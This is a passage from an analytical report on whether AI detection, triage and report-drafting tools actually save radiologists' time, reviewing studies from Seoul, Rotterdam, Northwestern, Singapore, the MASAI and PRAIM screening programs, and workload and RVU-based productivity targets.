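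| Seoul, randomized trial, 2025 | 172 s | 187 s | +9%, not significant |

The South Carolina result, which Imaging Technology News (2022) covered, is also one of the 11 reading-time results in Wenderott and colleagues' review, so it shouldn't count as separate support. The three heart and lung radiologists timed themselves with a stopwatch and knew when they were using AI. Their software found nodules, analyzed the heart and bones, and outlined structures automatically.

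McKee describes the 90-day pilot, in which radiologists read 738 chest CTs with a nodule tool and 1,192 without it. The investigators called the 0.8-minute saving statistically significant. Reading times varied by 10 minutes or more, so a simple comparison of the two averages would not reach significance, and the claim must depend on some other test. AuntMinnie's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* describes an experiment that found a larger saving as a percentage but a smaller one in seconds. The radiologists in that experiment also detected more cancers.

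The Rotterdam comparison is by far the largest, with 39,323 chest CTs. Jasika Paramasamy and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center compared the year before the hospital introduced a nodule tool with the year after, and published the results in *Radiology* in September 2026. They measured the time between the radiologist opening the scan and authorizing the report, which includes any interruptions.

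Hall (2026) reports in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* that chest radiologists saved 25% of their reporting time, but general radiologists saved only 2.6%. Paramasamy and colleagues think familiarity with the tool and a good fit with the existing workflow may explain the gap. Savings were also above average, at more than four minutes, for patients referred by cancer and lung specialists. Nodules are often the main concern in these patients.

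Emergency scans took 7.1% longer to report with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*. This seems plausible, because emergency doctors usually want to know about a blood clot or an injury, and an AI's list of small nodules gives the radiologist more to deal with.

The median reading time fell most for scans timed to the heartbeat, from 28.5 to 16.8 minutes. This drop is harder to explain, because doctors usually order these scans to examine the heart or the aorta, where a nodule tool is of little use. Something else may have changed at the hospital between the two years, such as who read these scans or how they wrote the reports. If so, the same change could account for part of the drop on other scans. Paramasamy and colleagues did not assess how complex the scans were or whether the radiologists' accuracy changed.

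The Seoul trial avoids this problem. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people who came for a health checkup to have their scans read with or without AI. Ten chest radiologists read the scans during the same months, and reading time was the main outcome. They took 15 seconds longer with AI, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.23). The range of effects compatible with the data, calculated from that P value, runs from about 10 seconds faster with AI to about 40 seconds slower. A saving of 15%, or 26 seconds, is therefore unlikely in this setting.

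The radiologists with AI described nodules in 52.9% of scans, compared with 32.6% without AI. If those additional scans with nodules accounted for the whole 15-second difference, each would have taken about 74 seconds longer, which is a plausible time for measuring a nodule, describing it and deciding on follow-up. The radiologists with AI also recommended a follow-up CT about twice as often, for 15.3% of people instead of 7.4%. Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer over about seven months, so the benefit of finding the extra nodules is still unclear.

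According to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, Hwang and colleagues' other explanations include poor integration with the hospital's image system and the extra scrutiny that radiologists may apply when the AI's output affects a real patient's care. In an experiment, a radiologist can accept a doubtful mark without sending anyone for another scan.

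### False marks and manual work

*Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) found that AI slowed both of the radiologists it timed at Lausanne University Hospital. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read 100 brain scans with and without AI, about 40 days apart, and the study balanced which came first. With AI, one radiologist's reading time rose from 107 to 122 seconds per scan and the other's from 89 to 103. Neither found significantly more aneurysms with AI.

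The model found 74% of the aneurysms and made an average of 1.6 false marks per scan. The 100 scans contained 47 aneurysms, so the radiologists had about 35 correct marks and about 160 false ones to review. A flag-rate calculation like the one for Yongin would predict a slowdown, because even most healthy people's scans would have had a false mark to dismiss. But brain artery scans don't always take longer to read with AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136 with AI.

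Results for prostate MRI are just as mixed. In the summary of *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, Ciccone, Garofano and colleagues (2025) mention a reduction in reading time of "up to 56%", which matches a fall from 423 to 185 seconds in one of the comparisons they list. Reading times also fell in two others, from 250 to 130 seconds and from 170 to 66, but hardly changed in a fourth, from 157 to 150 seconds, and rose in a fifth, from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes.

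In an experiment, AI can save time on manual work that radiologists wouldn't have to do in a clinic. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists looked for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. AI cut the median time from 38 to 30 seconds when they had to report every lesion, including harmless ones, and from 18 to 17 seconds when they had to report only suspicious ones. The time saved was mainly on reporting lesions that weren't suspicious.

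The same problem affects the largest relative time saving among the recent experiments. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that AI halved the median time per examination, from 6 seconds to 3. Six radiologists had to draw a box around a single lesion and score how likely it was to be cancer. In the session with AI, the software had already drawn the box, and the radiologists adjusted it only if they disagreed.

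They also read all 258 examinations without AI first and with AI two weeks later, so practice may have made them faster. Two of the six were no faster with AI. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the software. The 3 seconds may be a real saving on this task, but a breast ultrasound appointment involves much more, and none of the six had to scan a patient, check a mammogram or write a report.

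### Sorting the queue

Triage software helps mainly by shortening waiting times. In one American study reviewed by Wenderott and colleagues, the median wait for a head CT fell from 15 minutes 45 seconds to about 12 minutes. The median reading time rose from 4 minutes 50 seconds to 6 minutes 14 seconds, but this increase wasn't statistically significant.

The waiting time saved depends on how long the queue was to begin with. At another American hospital, the average wait for outpatients' head CTs fell from more than 11 hours to 1 hour 10 minutes. For emergency patients, it fell only from 85 minutes to 72, a drop that could be due to chance. Emergency scans already go near the front of the queue, so software can't move them forward much.

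Some hospitals saved no time with AI. In an Australian paper, the average time from scan to report rose from about 67 minutes to 80 after AI was introduced. French emergency radiologists using a triage tool for chest CT took about a minute longer to read each scan, at 15 minutes 36 seconds compared with 14 minutes 33 seconds without it. An alert can prompt a radiologist to start reading a scan sooner but also add something to check during the reading.

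In a Swiss paper, average reading time was 7 minutes shorter with a triage tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average without AI was 85 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4 hours 42 minutes, so the logged times must have included long interruptions.

### Fewer readings per mammogram

In breast screening, triage can save radiologists' time without anyone reading faster. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and that only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. One radiologist read the rest.

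This cut the reading workload, measured as the number of readings, by 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes that figure to a 2023 interim analysis. Double reading takes 200 readings for 100 women, and a 44% reduction leaves 112, so about 12 of the 100 women still had a second reader. Even if each remaining reading took 75% longer with AI, the total reading time would still be slightly lower.

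*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial met its aim of ruling out a meaningful increase in these cancers.

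Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group. According to epocrates, 98.5% of healthy women in each group correctly got a normal result. MASAI is much stronger evidence than most of the reading-time research because it is large and randomized and followed the women long enough for missed cancers to appear. It supports reading most mammograms once instead of twice, but not spending less time on each reading.

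Replacing the second radiologist with AI on every mammogram can create new work, because someone has to settle the cases where the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree, a step known as arbitration. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) compared 13 papers, most of them simulations with past mammograms, covering about a million screenings in total. When AI took the second reader's place, initial readings usually fell by half. Arbitrations fell by 21% in one paper but roughly quadrupled in two others.

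The net effect depends on how long an arbitration takes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* gives figures for two centers, where AI cut the number of readings from 91,204 to 45,602 but raised the number of arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the paper estimates a time saving of 40%, but it leaves the original arbitrations out of the starting total. Including them lowers the saving to about 34%, which is still large. An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading to cancel the saving. The 34% is also an estimate, because nobody timed the arbitrations.

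### Less time per reading

In the German PRAIM project, two radiologists still read each examination, so any saving had to come from shorter readings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers screenings of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged the 57% of examinations it rated least suspicious as "normal", and radiologists who used the AI viewer could see the tag in their worklist. They took a median of 16 seconds to read a tagged examination and 30 seconds to read an unclassified one. The means were 39 and 67 seconds, respectively.

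These figures don't show that the tag saved time, because normal mammograms are easier to read anyway. To measure the effect, Eisemann and colleagues would have needed reading times for similar mammograms without the tag. Radiologists could choose between the AI viewer and their usual software for each examination, and the control group consisted of examinations that neither radiologist had reported in the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues write that they could not measure reading times in this group for technical reasons, presumably because radiologists read these examinations in other companies' software.

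The chest X-rays from Yongin give some idea of what reading times in PRAIM might have been without the tag. When radiologists couldn't see the AI's scores, they still spent 29% less time on X-rays it had scored as clean than on those it had flagged. With the scores displayed, the gap was 42%. In PRAIM, the gap between the means was 43%. If mammograms resemble chest X-rays in this respect, more than half of PRAIM's gap would have existed without any tag.

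PRAIM's software also includes a "safety net" for examinations that the AI classifies as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads the examination without seeing the AI's marks. Only if the radiologist calls it unsuspicious does an alert show the suspicious area, and the radiologist must then accept or reject the suggestion. These examinations took a median of 99 seconds, partly because the radiologist had to look twice.

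The extra time is easy to justify. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group and accepted it in 1,077. Of these, 204 led to a cancer diagnosis, or about one for every 11 alerts seen. If each alert added 69 seconds, the difference between the median reading times for safety-net and unclassified examinations, the total was about 43 hours, or less than a second per examination in the AI group. The other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway, so the number caught only by the safety net is probably lower than 204.

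A screening program could save much more time by not having radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal. When Eisemann and colleagues modeled this, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group. Tagged examinations made up 59% of the AI group but, at 39 seconds each, only about 46% of its reading time. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations, and these would have gone undetected at that screening if no one had read them.

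## When AI drafts the report: what part of the work gets shorter?

Radiologists who use detection aids and triage tools still write the report themselves. A drafting tool writes a first version, so the radiologist's main task becomes checking the draft. How long checking takes depends on what kind of mistake the draft contains.

When the draft describes a little fluid at the base of the left lung, the radiologist can check that spot in a few seconds and delete the sentence if there is no fluid. But if the draft leaves out a nodule behind the heart, the radiologist will find it only by searching the whole X-ray, just as they would have without AI. Even a correct sentence such as "no pneumothorax" takes longer to verify than to read, because the radiologist has to look along the edges of both lungs for signs of collapse.

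The radiologist therefore still has to search the images, compare them with earlier ones and reach a conclusion if the signature is to mean what it meant before. The draft can replace only the dictating and typing. At Northwestern, according to the supplement to Huang and colleagues' paper, radiologists must attest that they interpreted the images independently and amended the draft as needed. Only fully qualified radiologists can use the drafts, and the doctors who ordered the X-rays can't see them.

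Six comparisons give savings of 8% to 73%, but they time different things.

| Comparison | Without AI text | With AI text | Change | What the clock covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, X-rays in clinical care | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | −15.5% | Started when the radiologist opened the study |
| Singapore, chest X-rays | 2 min | 32 s | −73% | Opening the study to final report |
| Three Chinese hospitals, chest X-rays | 147.6 s | 120.6 s | −18% | Resident's first look to finished report, before a senior's review |
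| Munich, chest X-rays | 114.3 s | 105.4 s | −8%, not significant | First keystroke to last |
| Pilot with simulated drafts, chest CT | 573 s | 435 s | −24% | Opening the study to signature |
| NVIDIA, chest and abdominal CT | 26.3 min | 13.1 min | −50% | Reported time to interpret the scan and write the report |

The Singapore and pilot figures are medians, and the others are means.

### One radiologist and most of the saved hours

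The Northwestern study is the largest of these comparisons and the only one in which radiologists signed AI-drafted reports in their ordinary work. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts against 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before adopting the tool. The outcome they call documentation time was measured from when the radiologist first opened the X-ray, so it includes time spent looking at the images. The 29 seconds saved could therefore have come from viewing, documentation or both.

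Radiologists chose when to use the AI template rather than having X-rays randomly assigned to it, so they may have used it more for X-rays they expected to be easy. A general speedup in the department is a less likely explanation for the shorter times, because a control group of radiologists without the tool went from 184 to 194 seconds over the same period, a change that could be due to chance.

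The supplement also lists the times of all 22 radiologists who used the drafts. Fifteen became faster and seven became slower. The four heaviest users reported 77% of the X-rays. For three of them, the average time per X-ray changed by less than 3 seconds, while for the other it fell by almost 59 seconds.

Multiplying each radiologist's average saving by the number of X-rays they reported gives a total of about 61 hours, close to the 63 hours in the paper. One radiologist accounts for about 49 of those hours. The other 21 saved an average of 5 seconds per X-ray, or about 4%.

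The published average saving of 29.4 seconds is much higher than the average per X-ray, about 18.5 seconds, because it describes the average radiologist. It is close to the 28.5 seconds you get by giving all 22 radiologists equal weight, so that someone who used 29 drafts counts as much as someone who used 3,267. Huang and colleagues found that the result stayed significant when they removed any single radiologist, which is reassuring about the average radiologist. But a department that wants to predict how many hours it will save needs the average per X-ray, which in this study depends heavily on one person.

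To check quality, other radiologists reviewed 800 of the X-rays, half of them reported with AI drafts, without knowing which. They interpreted each image themselves before grading the report on a four-point scale. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Radiologists also issued corrections to about the same number of signed reports, 17 with drafts and 16 without.

Neither result rules out a modest increase in serious misses. If one report in 100 contains a critical error, about 4 in 400 will, and an increase to 8 could easily be due to chance. Counting corrections is an even weaker test because it includes only errors that somebody noticed.

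### Reading the same cases twice

The largest reduction in time comes from a study at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported the same X-rays with it four weeks later. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds overall, and from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays that the AI classed as normal.

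The software is simpler than Northwestern's. It looks for ten types of finding and shows each one as a tag, with a heat map and a probability. The radiologist accepts or rejects each tag, and accepted tags go into a structured report. Radiologists can type in anything else they see, such as a catheter or a bone lesion. If there are no tags, a normal report is nearly ready to sign.

Sridharan and colleagues describe this as a real-world study, and the first session was part of the hospital's daily work. In the second, the radiologists reread X-rays they had already reported, so their readings no longer had the same consequences for patients. Four weeks is long enough to forget most chest X-rays, but the AI session always came second, so any benefit from practice or memory would count in the AI's favor.

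The two sessions also used different clocks. The hospital's image system timed the unaided reports, apparently in whole minutes, since the median was exactly 2 for normal, nonurgent and urgent X-rays. The AI platform timed the AI-assisted reports in seconds. Depending on the rounding, an unaided "2 minutes" could be anything from just over one minute to just under three. Rounding can't account for a saving this large, but it does make the 73% figure approximate.

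The average turnaround time fell even more, from 876 minutes to 82. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, so it depends partly on how long the sessions lasted and isn't comparable with the turnaround times hospitals usually report.

The researchers did not assess accuracy, but they report how often radiologists disagreed with the AI and take this as evidence that radiologists stayed vigilant. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding from 492 X-rays (46.7%). If all of these were among the 639 that the AI had not classed as normal, radiologists removed something from about three-quarters of the X-rays with tags. That much disagreement is a good sign that they were examining the tags.

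Radiologists added a finding that the AI had not flagged in only 33 X-rays (3.1%). The AI may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have searched less once they had dealt with its tags. The same radiologist had already reported each X-ray without AI, so comparing the two reports would show which findings were missing from the later, AI-assisted one. Other radiologists could then judge whether those findings were real.

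An assessment of NVIDIA's CT model has a more serious problem with repeated readings. For *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists interpreted ten CTs without AI. After each one, they took a short break and reviewed the same scan with the AI's reasoning and report. The average time halved, from 26 minutes to 13. But the radiologists already knew each scan from the first reading, so they would probably have been much faster the second time even without AI. The 50% saving is therefore weak evidence of how long they would take to read an unfamiliar scan with an AI draft.

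Drafts may still help radiologists think. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a radiologist who reconsidered a conclusion after the AI connected an enlarged heart with hazy lungs and suggested heart failure. Radiologists in the paper's assessment also saved time, although they confirmed every finding and adjusted the text.

### Drafts with planted errors

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of repeated readings by having each reader report each scan only once. Three readers, one qualified radiologist and two residents, each reported 20 chest CTs, half with a draft and half with the usual template for a normal scan. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, simulated the AI drafts from the scans' original reports without analyzing the images. For half of the scans, it inserted one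 to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission.

The median time fell by 24%. For one of the three readers, the mean time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds, although the median fell slightly, from 904 to 879. A few difficult scans may have taken this reader much longer with a draft.

An experienced radiologist then checked the finished reports for clinically significant errors and found about 8 in the 30 reports that started from drafts and 11 in the 29 that started from templates, too few to show a difference. Roughly 15 of the 30 drafts would have contained planted errors, so the readers started with at least 15 errors and probably more. They must have corrected many of these, unless most were too minor to count.

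This is encouraging evidence that radiologists can catch a draft's mistakes, at least in an experiment with no worklist waiting and a median of more than seven minutes per scan. The software also helped them by highlighting every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false. This made false findings stand out but couldn't draw attention to omissions. Acosta and colleagues don't report separately how many planted omissions the radiologists left uncorrected, which would be the most useful number for judging whether they had searched the scans themselves.

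Four members of the team work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company that Pranav Rajpurkar, the senior researcher, co-founded.

### Faster residents, and a signer nobody timed

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a drafting model called Janus-Pro-CXR at three hospitals in China. Twenty residents were randomly assigned to work with or without it. For each of 296 patients, one resident from each group reported the same chest X-rays. Residents with AI were 27 seconds faster on average, and a panel of five radiologists gave their reports slightly higher quality scores, 4.36 out of 5 compared with 4.12.

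The randomization is a strength, but each group had only ten residents. If chance put a few naturally fast residents in the AI group, they would be faster on every X-ray. The published range of uncertainty, 19 to 35 seconds, comes from comparing 296 pairs of reports, which treats the patients as the source of chance variation. Also allowing for differences between the 20 residents would probably widen the range.

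A senior radiologist reviewed and revised both groups' drafts before issuing the final report, but Bai and colleagues did not time this step. They suggest that clearer drafts may also speed up the senior's review, though it could slow down if the senior has to correct confidently worded mistakes. They calculate that saving 27 seconds on each of 200 X-rays would free 90 minutes a day, but in this trial that would be the residents' time.

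The drafts may also have changed the diagnoses. Residents with AI diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, and residents without AI diagnosed it in 36.1% of the same patients, a difference of about 48 people. Bai and colleagues think AI gave residents the confidence to turn a vague "possible" into a definite diagnosis. But if the drafts overreported pneumonia, the residents may have followed them. Deciding between these explanations would take an independent check on who had pneumonia, such as a CT or the patient's later course.

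### How much radiologists change

Radiologists at Northwestern changed most drafts considerably. If they had often signed drafts unedited, that might have suggested that they weren't checking them. Huang and colleagues counted the words that radiologists substituted, added or deleted, and divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays, or about 31 changes per 100 words, and 0.63 for other X-rays. In three-quarters of the chest drafts, the figure was at least 0.16, so radiologists signed at most about a quarter of them unedited.

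Some of the edits changed the medical content. In one published example, the draft for a patient awaiting a possible lung transplant described signs of fibrosis, and the radiologist replaced this with a nodular spot that was new since the previous X-ray. In another, the radiologist changed swelling in the lungs from "improved" to "unchanged". Many other edits are probably stylistic, and a radiologist can make those without looking at the image again. A high edit rate is therefore better evidence that radiologists read the draft than that they searched the X-ray.

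Editing also uses up some of the saved time. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, each changed word was associated with about 1.2 extra seconds, so changing 25 words would use up about as much time as the average draft saved. This association may partly reflect harder X-rays, which need more edits and would have taken longer anyway.

Radiologists might well edit each other's reports too. In one experiment covered by the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026), readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. In another, readers spent longer editing AI-written impressions (18 seconds) than radiologist-written ones (12 seconds), and changed about twice as many words. An impression is only a few lines long, so a radiologist who already knows what to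 write may gain little from a draft.

A review of 101 papers on AI-written medical reports rated none at low risk of bias. Only 15 of the papers examined clinicians using AI text while drafting. Most of the others evaluated reports that AI had written alone. Such studies can show whether a draft is good, but not whether it saves anyone time.

### Documentation or viewing?

The Munich experiment comes closest to timing the writing alone. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues had three radiologists type reports on 50 chest X-rays with and without AI. The software suggested the next few words in gray as the radiologist typed, rather than providing a full draft. Timing ran from the first keystroke to the last, so it excluded any time spent studying the X-ray before typing.

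Writing time fell by 9 seconds, or 8%, which could be due to chance. One radiologist saved 27% and another 11%, while the third took 9% longer. The two who saved time accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The third radiologist accepted 41%, and still had to take a moment to read each suggestion they rejected.

Pellegrini and colleagues also report an 18% saving on the reports that had taken longest to write without AI, and a 13% slowdown on the quickest ones, although the slowdown was not significant. They interpret this as a benefit for complex cases, but at least some of the pattern is likely to be a statistical artifact. A report can take unusually long because the X-ray is complex, or because the radiologist happened to be slow that time. Reports that were slow by chance will tend to be quicker on another attempt, with or without AI, and unusually quick reports will tend to be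 slower.

If AI drafts saved only documentation time, the percentage saving should be largest where only the writing was timed. The Munich experiment timed only the writing, but its saving is the smallest in the table. This could be because it tested autocomplete, which may be less useful than a complete draft. Some of the larger savings elsewhere could also have come from radiologists spending less time viewing the images. The Munich experiment had only three radiologists, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

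The size of a saving can also help show which part of the work got shorter. If a radiologist spends 10 seconds looking at an X-ray and 20 seconds writing the report, a draft can save at most 20 seconds without shortening the viewing. Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Value of using a generative AI model in chest radiography reporting*, found that AI-written preliminary reports cut the time per chest X-ray from 34.2 seconds to 19.8. Some of the researchers had ties to the model's developer. For all 14.4 seconds to have come from writing, radiologists must have spent at least that long on it before.

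Eye tracking could show how much of the time saved comes from looking at the images for less time. It records where a radiologist looks and for how long, so researchers could compare the time spent on the images with the time spent on the text. They could also see whether radiologists with a draft still look at the parts of the image that the draft doesn't mention. The six comparisons in the table used software logs or reported times instead.

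### What a 12-second sign-off can show

The median time of 12 seconds in Singapore could still include a proper look at the image. The radiologists in Yongin took about 13 seconds to read and report a normal chest X-ray without AI. Experienced radiologists recognize many normal X-rays quickly, and a ready-made normal report leaves them little to write.

A quarter of the normal X-rays in Singapore took 8 seconds or less, and the logs don't show what the radiologists did in that time. They may have only glanced at the AI's result and clicked. A sign-off within a second or two would be good evidence that nobody had searched the image, but a longer one wouldn't prove that somebody had, because a radiologist can spend a minute correcting the wording of a draft and only a few seconds on the X-ray.

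Good average accuracy also doesn't show whether the radiologist is checking the AI's draft, because most of the X-rays that the AI calls normal really are normal. To find out, researchers have to examine the few that aren't.

Those X-rays would probably also get the least attention. In Singapore, the median time with AI was 14 seconds for X-rays with no reported findings, 45 seconds for those with one finding and 62 seconds for those with two. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since findings take time to assess and describe. But when the AI misses the only abnormality on an X-ray, the radiologist has no tags to review and a normal report ready to sign, so that X-ray joins the group with a median of 12 seconds.

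## Where the saved minutes go: scan volumes, staffing and productivity targets

Timed comparisons of AI usually stop when the radiologist finishes reading the scan. In a working department another scan is waiting, and the worklist, the productivity target and the pay scheme all affect whether the radiologist spends a saved minute on the current scan or the next one. The pressure to read more was growing well before hospitals had AI to draft reports.

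### More scans, but not for every radiologist

The US had 38,306 practicing radiologists in 2022, 12% more than in 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew almost as fast, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Rula (2024) reports that the average Medicare patient also got 13% more imaging in 2021 than in 2005, measured in relative value units. Over the same period, Medicare's payments to radiologists per patient fell 29.1% after inflation.

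Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* reports on an analysis of more than 46 million examinations at about 170 US sites. Volume rose by roughly 31% between 2018 and early 2024, while the number of working radiologists rose by nearly 24%. The average daily load per radiologist hardly changed, from 49.1 studies to 49.4.

Large increases and decreases offset each other in the average. In the top quarter, radiologists went from 56.6 studies a day to 73.9, about 31% more. In an eight-hour day, that reduces the time available for each study from 8.5 minutes to 6.5. They also went from 38.6 clinical days every three months to 46.2, so they reported about 56% more studies in total. In the bottom quarter, the load fell from nearly 79 studies a day to 54.

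The researchers seem to have grouped radiologists by how much their load changed, because the quarter that Radiology Business calls the busiest was reading far less in 2018 than the bottom quarter. Grouping them this way will always produce one quarter with a large rise and another with a large fall, even if people are only swapping jobs. A radiologist who moves from X-rays to MRI will also read fewer studies a day without slowing down. Some radiologists clearly work much faster than in 2018, but the figures don't show that a fixed group of busy people absorbed the growth.

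Patients are also waiting longer for results. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports research from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute showing that the time from an outpatient scan to its interpretation rose by 177% for Medicare patients between 2014 and 2024. Nearly all of the increase came after 2021, with rises of 60% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. The often-quoted figure of about 110% is from the same team's earlier paper, whose data ended in 2023. The American College of Radiology, which set up the institute, campaigns on Medicare pay, but the figures come from Medicare claims.

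The average waits were short, despite the large percentage increase. AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase* gives the averages behind the earlier paper as 0.091 days in 2014 and 0.193 days in 2023. Claims normally record dates, not clock times, so a study read on the day of the scan probably counts as zero. In that case, at most about 9 in 100 studies waited until a later day in 2014 and 19 in 100 in 2023. Most outpatients still got a same-day reading, but the share who didn't may have doubled.

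### Nights in the Netherlands and shortages in the UK

Bruls and Kwee (2020) found in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* that on-call workload at a large Dutch hospital roughly quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. They converted each January's night, weekend and holiday studies into Dutch relative value units, and the total rose from 6,187 to 24,584. The hospital did not add any on-call radiologists.

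The size of the increase depends on whether 2006 is used as the starting year. The data contain 1,253 on-call studies for January 2006 and 2,980 for January 2007. Imaging is unlikely to have more than doubled in a year, so the 2006 records seem to be incomplete. From 2007 to 2020, the workload rose by 62%, which is still a large increase for the same number of radiologists.

The number of studies fell by 8% between January 2007 and January 2020. Doctors ordered fewer X-rays, but CTs, which take much longer to read, rose from 323 to 817 a month. A manager who counted only studies would have wrongly concluded that there was less work at night.

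The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* received responses from the heads of every UK radiology department. *UK radiology workforce gap widens* reports the college's estimate that the UK is short of radiologists by 32%, or more than 2,300 full-time consultants, and its forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2030. The estimate depends on how many radiologists the college thinks the country should have, and the college campaigns for more training posts. The long waits are easier to verify. NHS England data show that nearly one million scan results took more than a month in 2025, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*.

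British departments cope partly by buying in help. In 2025 they spent a record £362 million on outsourcing, extra in-house sessions and temporary doctors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. Outsourcing has the same weakness as an AI draft, because somebody may have to check a report they didn't write. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 90% of radiology leaders are concerned that outsourced reports need double-checking. If local radiologists do the checking, the hospital loses part of the time it paid for.

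### How a target becomes a time budget

A yearly target in work RVUs doesn't mention minutes. To find them, divide the radiologist's yearly reading time by the target and multiply by the value of the study:

minutes per study = 60 × *H* × *w* ÷ *T*

Here *H* is the number of reading hours in a year, *w* is the study's work RVUs and *T* is the annual target. RadioGyan, a radiology education website, lists the 2026 Medicare values of *w* as 0.21 for a two-view chest X-ray and 1.77 for a CT of the abdomen and pelvis with contrast.

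A plausible annual target is 12,940 work RVUs, the workload at which US radiologists were least likely to change jobs, according to research that Imaging Technology News (2026) covered in March. Reading hours are harder to estimate. The radiologists in the 46-million-study analysis averaged 39.1 clinical days per quarter, which would be about 1,250 hours a year at eight hours a day. Others work more days, so the table also includes higher annual hours.

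| Reading hours per year | Budget for a chest X-ray | Budget for an abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1 min 13 s | 10 min 16 s |
| 1,500 | 1 min 28 s | 12 min 19 s |
| 1,750 | 1 min 42 s | 14 min 22 s |

All three CT budgets are shorter than the 16 minutes the two Basel radiologists needed. A radiologist can still meet the target by reading X-rays faster than their budget. With 1,500 hours, each 16-minute CT runs over by 3 minutes 41 seconds. Reporting a chest X-ray in 40 seconds would save 48 seconds, so five X-rays would make up for one CT. A radiologist who reads only CTs must read them faster or work longer.

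Work RVUs may also affect which patients wait. In 2024, turnaround times rose by 35.4% for X-rays but only 11.6% for CT and 4.5% for MRI. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* suggests that work RVUs favor reading CTs and MRIs first, though these patients may also need their results sooner.

Whether a CT earns more units per minute than a chest X-ray depends on how long the X-ray takes. A 16-minute CT and a chest X-ray earn the same number of units per minute if the radiologist reports the X-ray in 114 seconds. The CT would earn more at Northwestern, where X-rays averaged 189 seconds without AI, while the X-ray would earn far more at the 15 seconds that radiologists took in Yongin. A drafting tool that cut X-ray times from above 114 seconds to below it could change the order in which radiologists want to read scans, even if the productivity target stayed the same.

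Payment per study has a similar effect to a target. Orbit CME's *wRVU Calculator for Radiologists* puts the median rate at about $50 per work RVU, though this is a vendor's figure. At that rate, a chest X-ray earns $10.50 and an abdominal CT $88.50. Suppose AI lets a radiologist finish 20 CTs in 180 minutes instead of 240. At the new pace, the radiologist could read six more CTs in the spare hour and earn another $531. Spending that hour looking longer at the first 20 would earn nothing extra.

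Some employers don't use Medicare's units. Radiology Partners, for example, has its own "time-based work units", with separate values for emergency, inpatient and outpatient studies, according to Orbit CME's *Radiology Partners TBWU Calculator*. Units based on time could give fairer credit for a difficult scan. They would also let an employer reduce the credit for a study once AI makes it faster to report, which has the same effect as raising the target.

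### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

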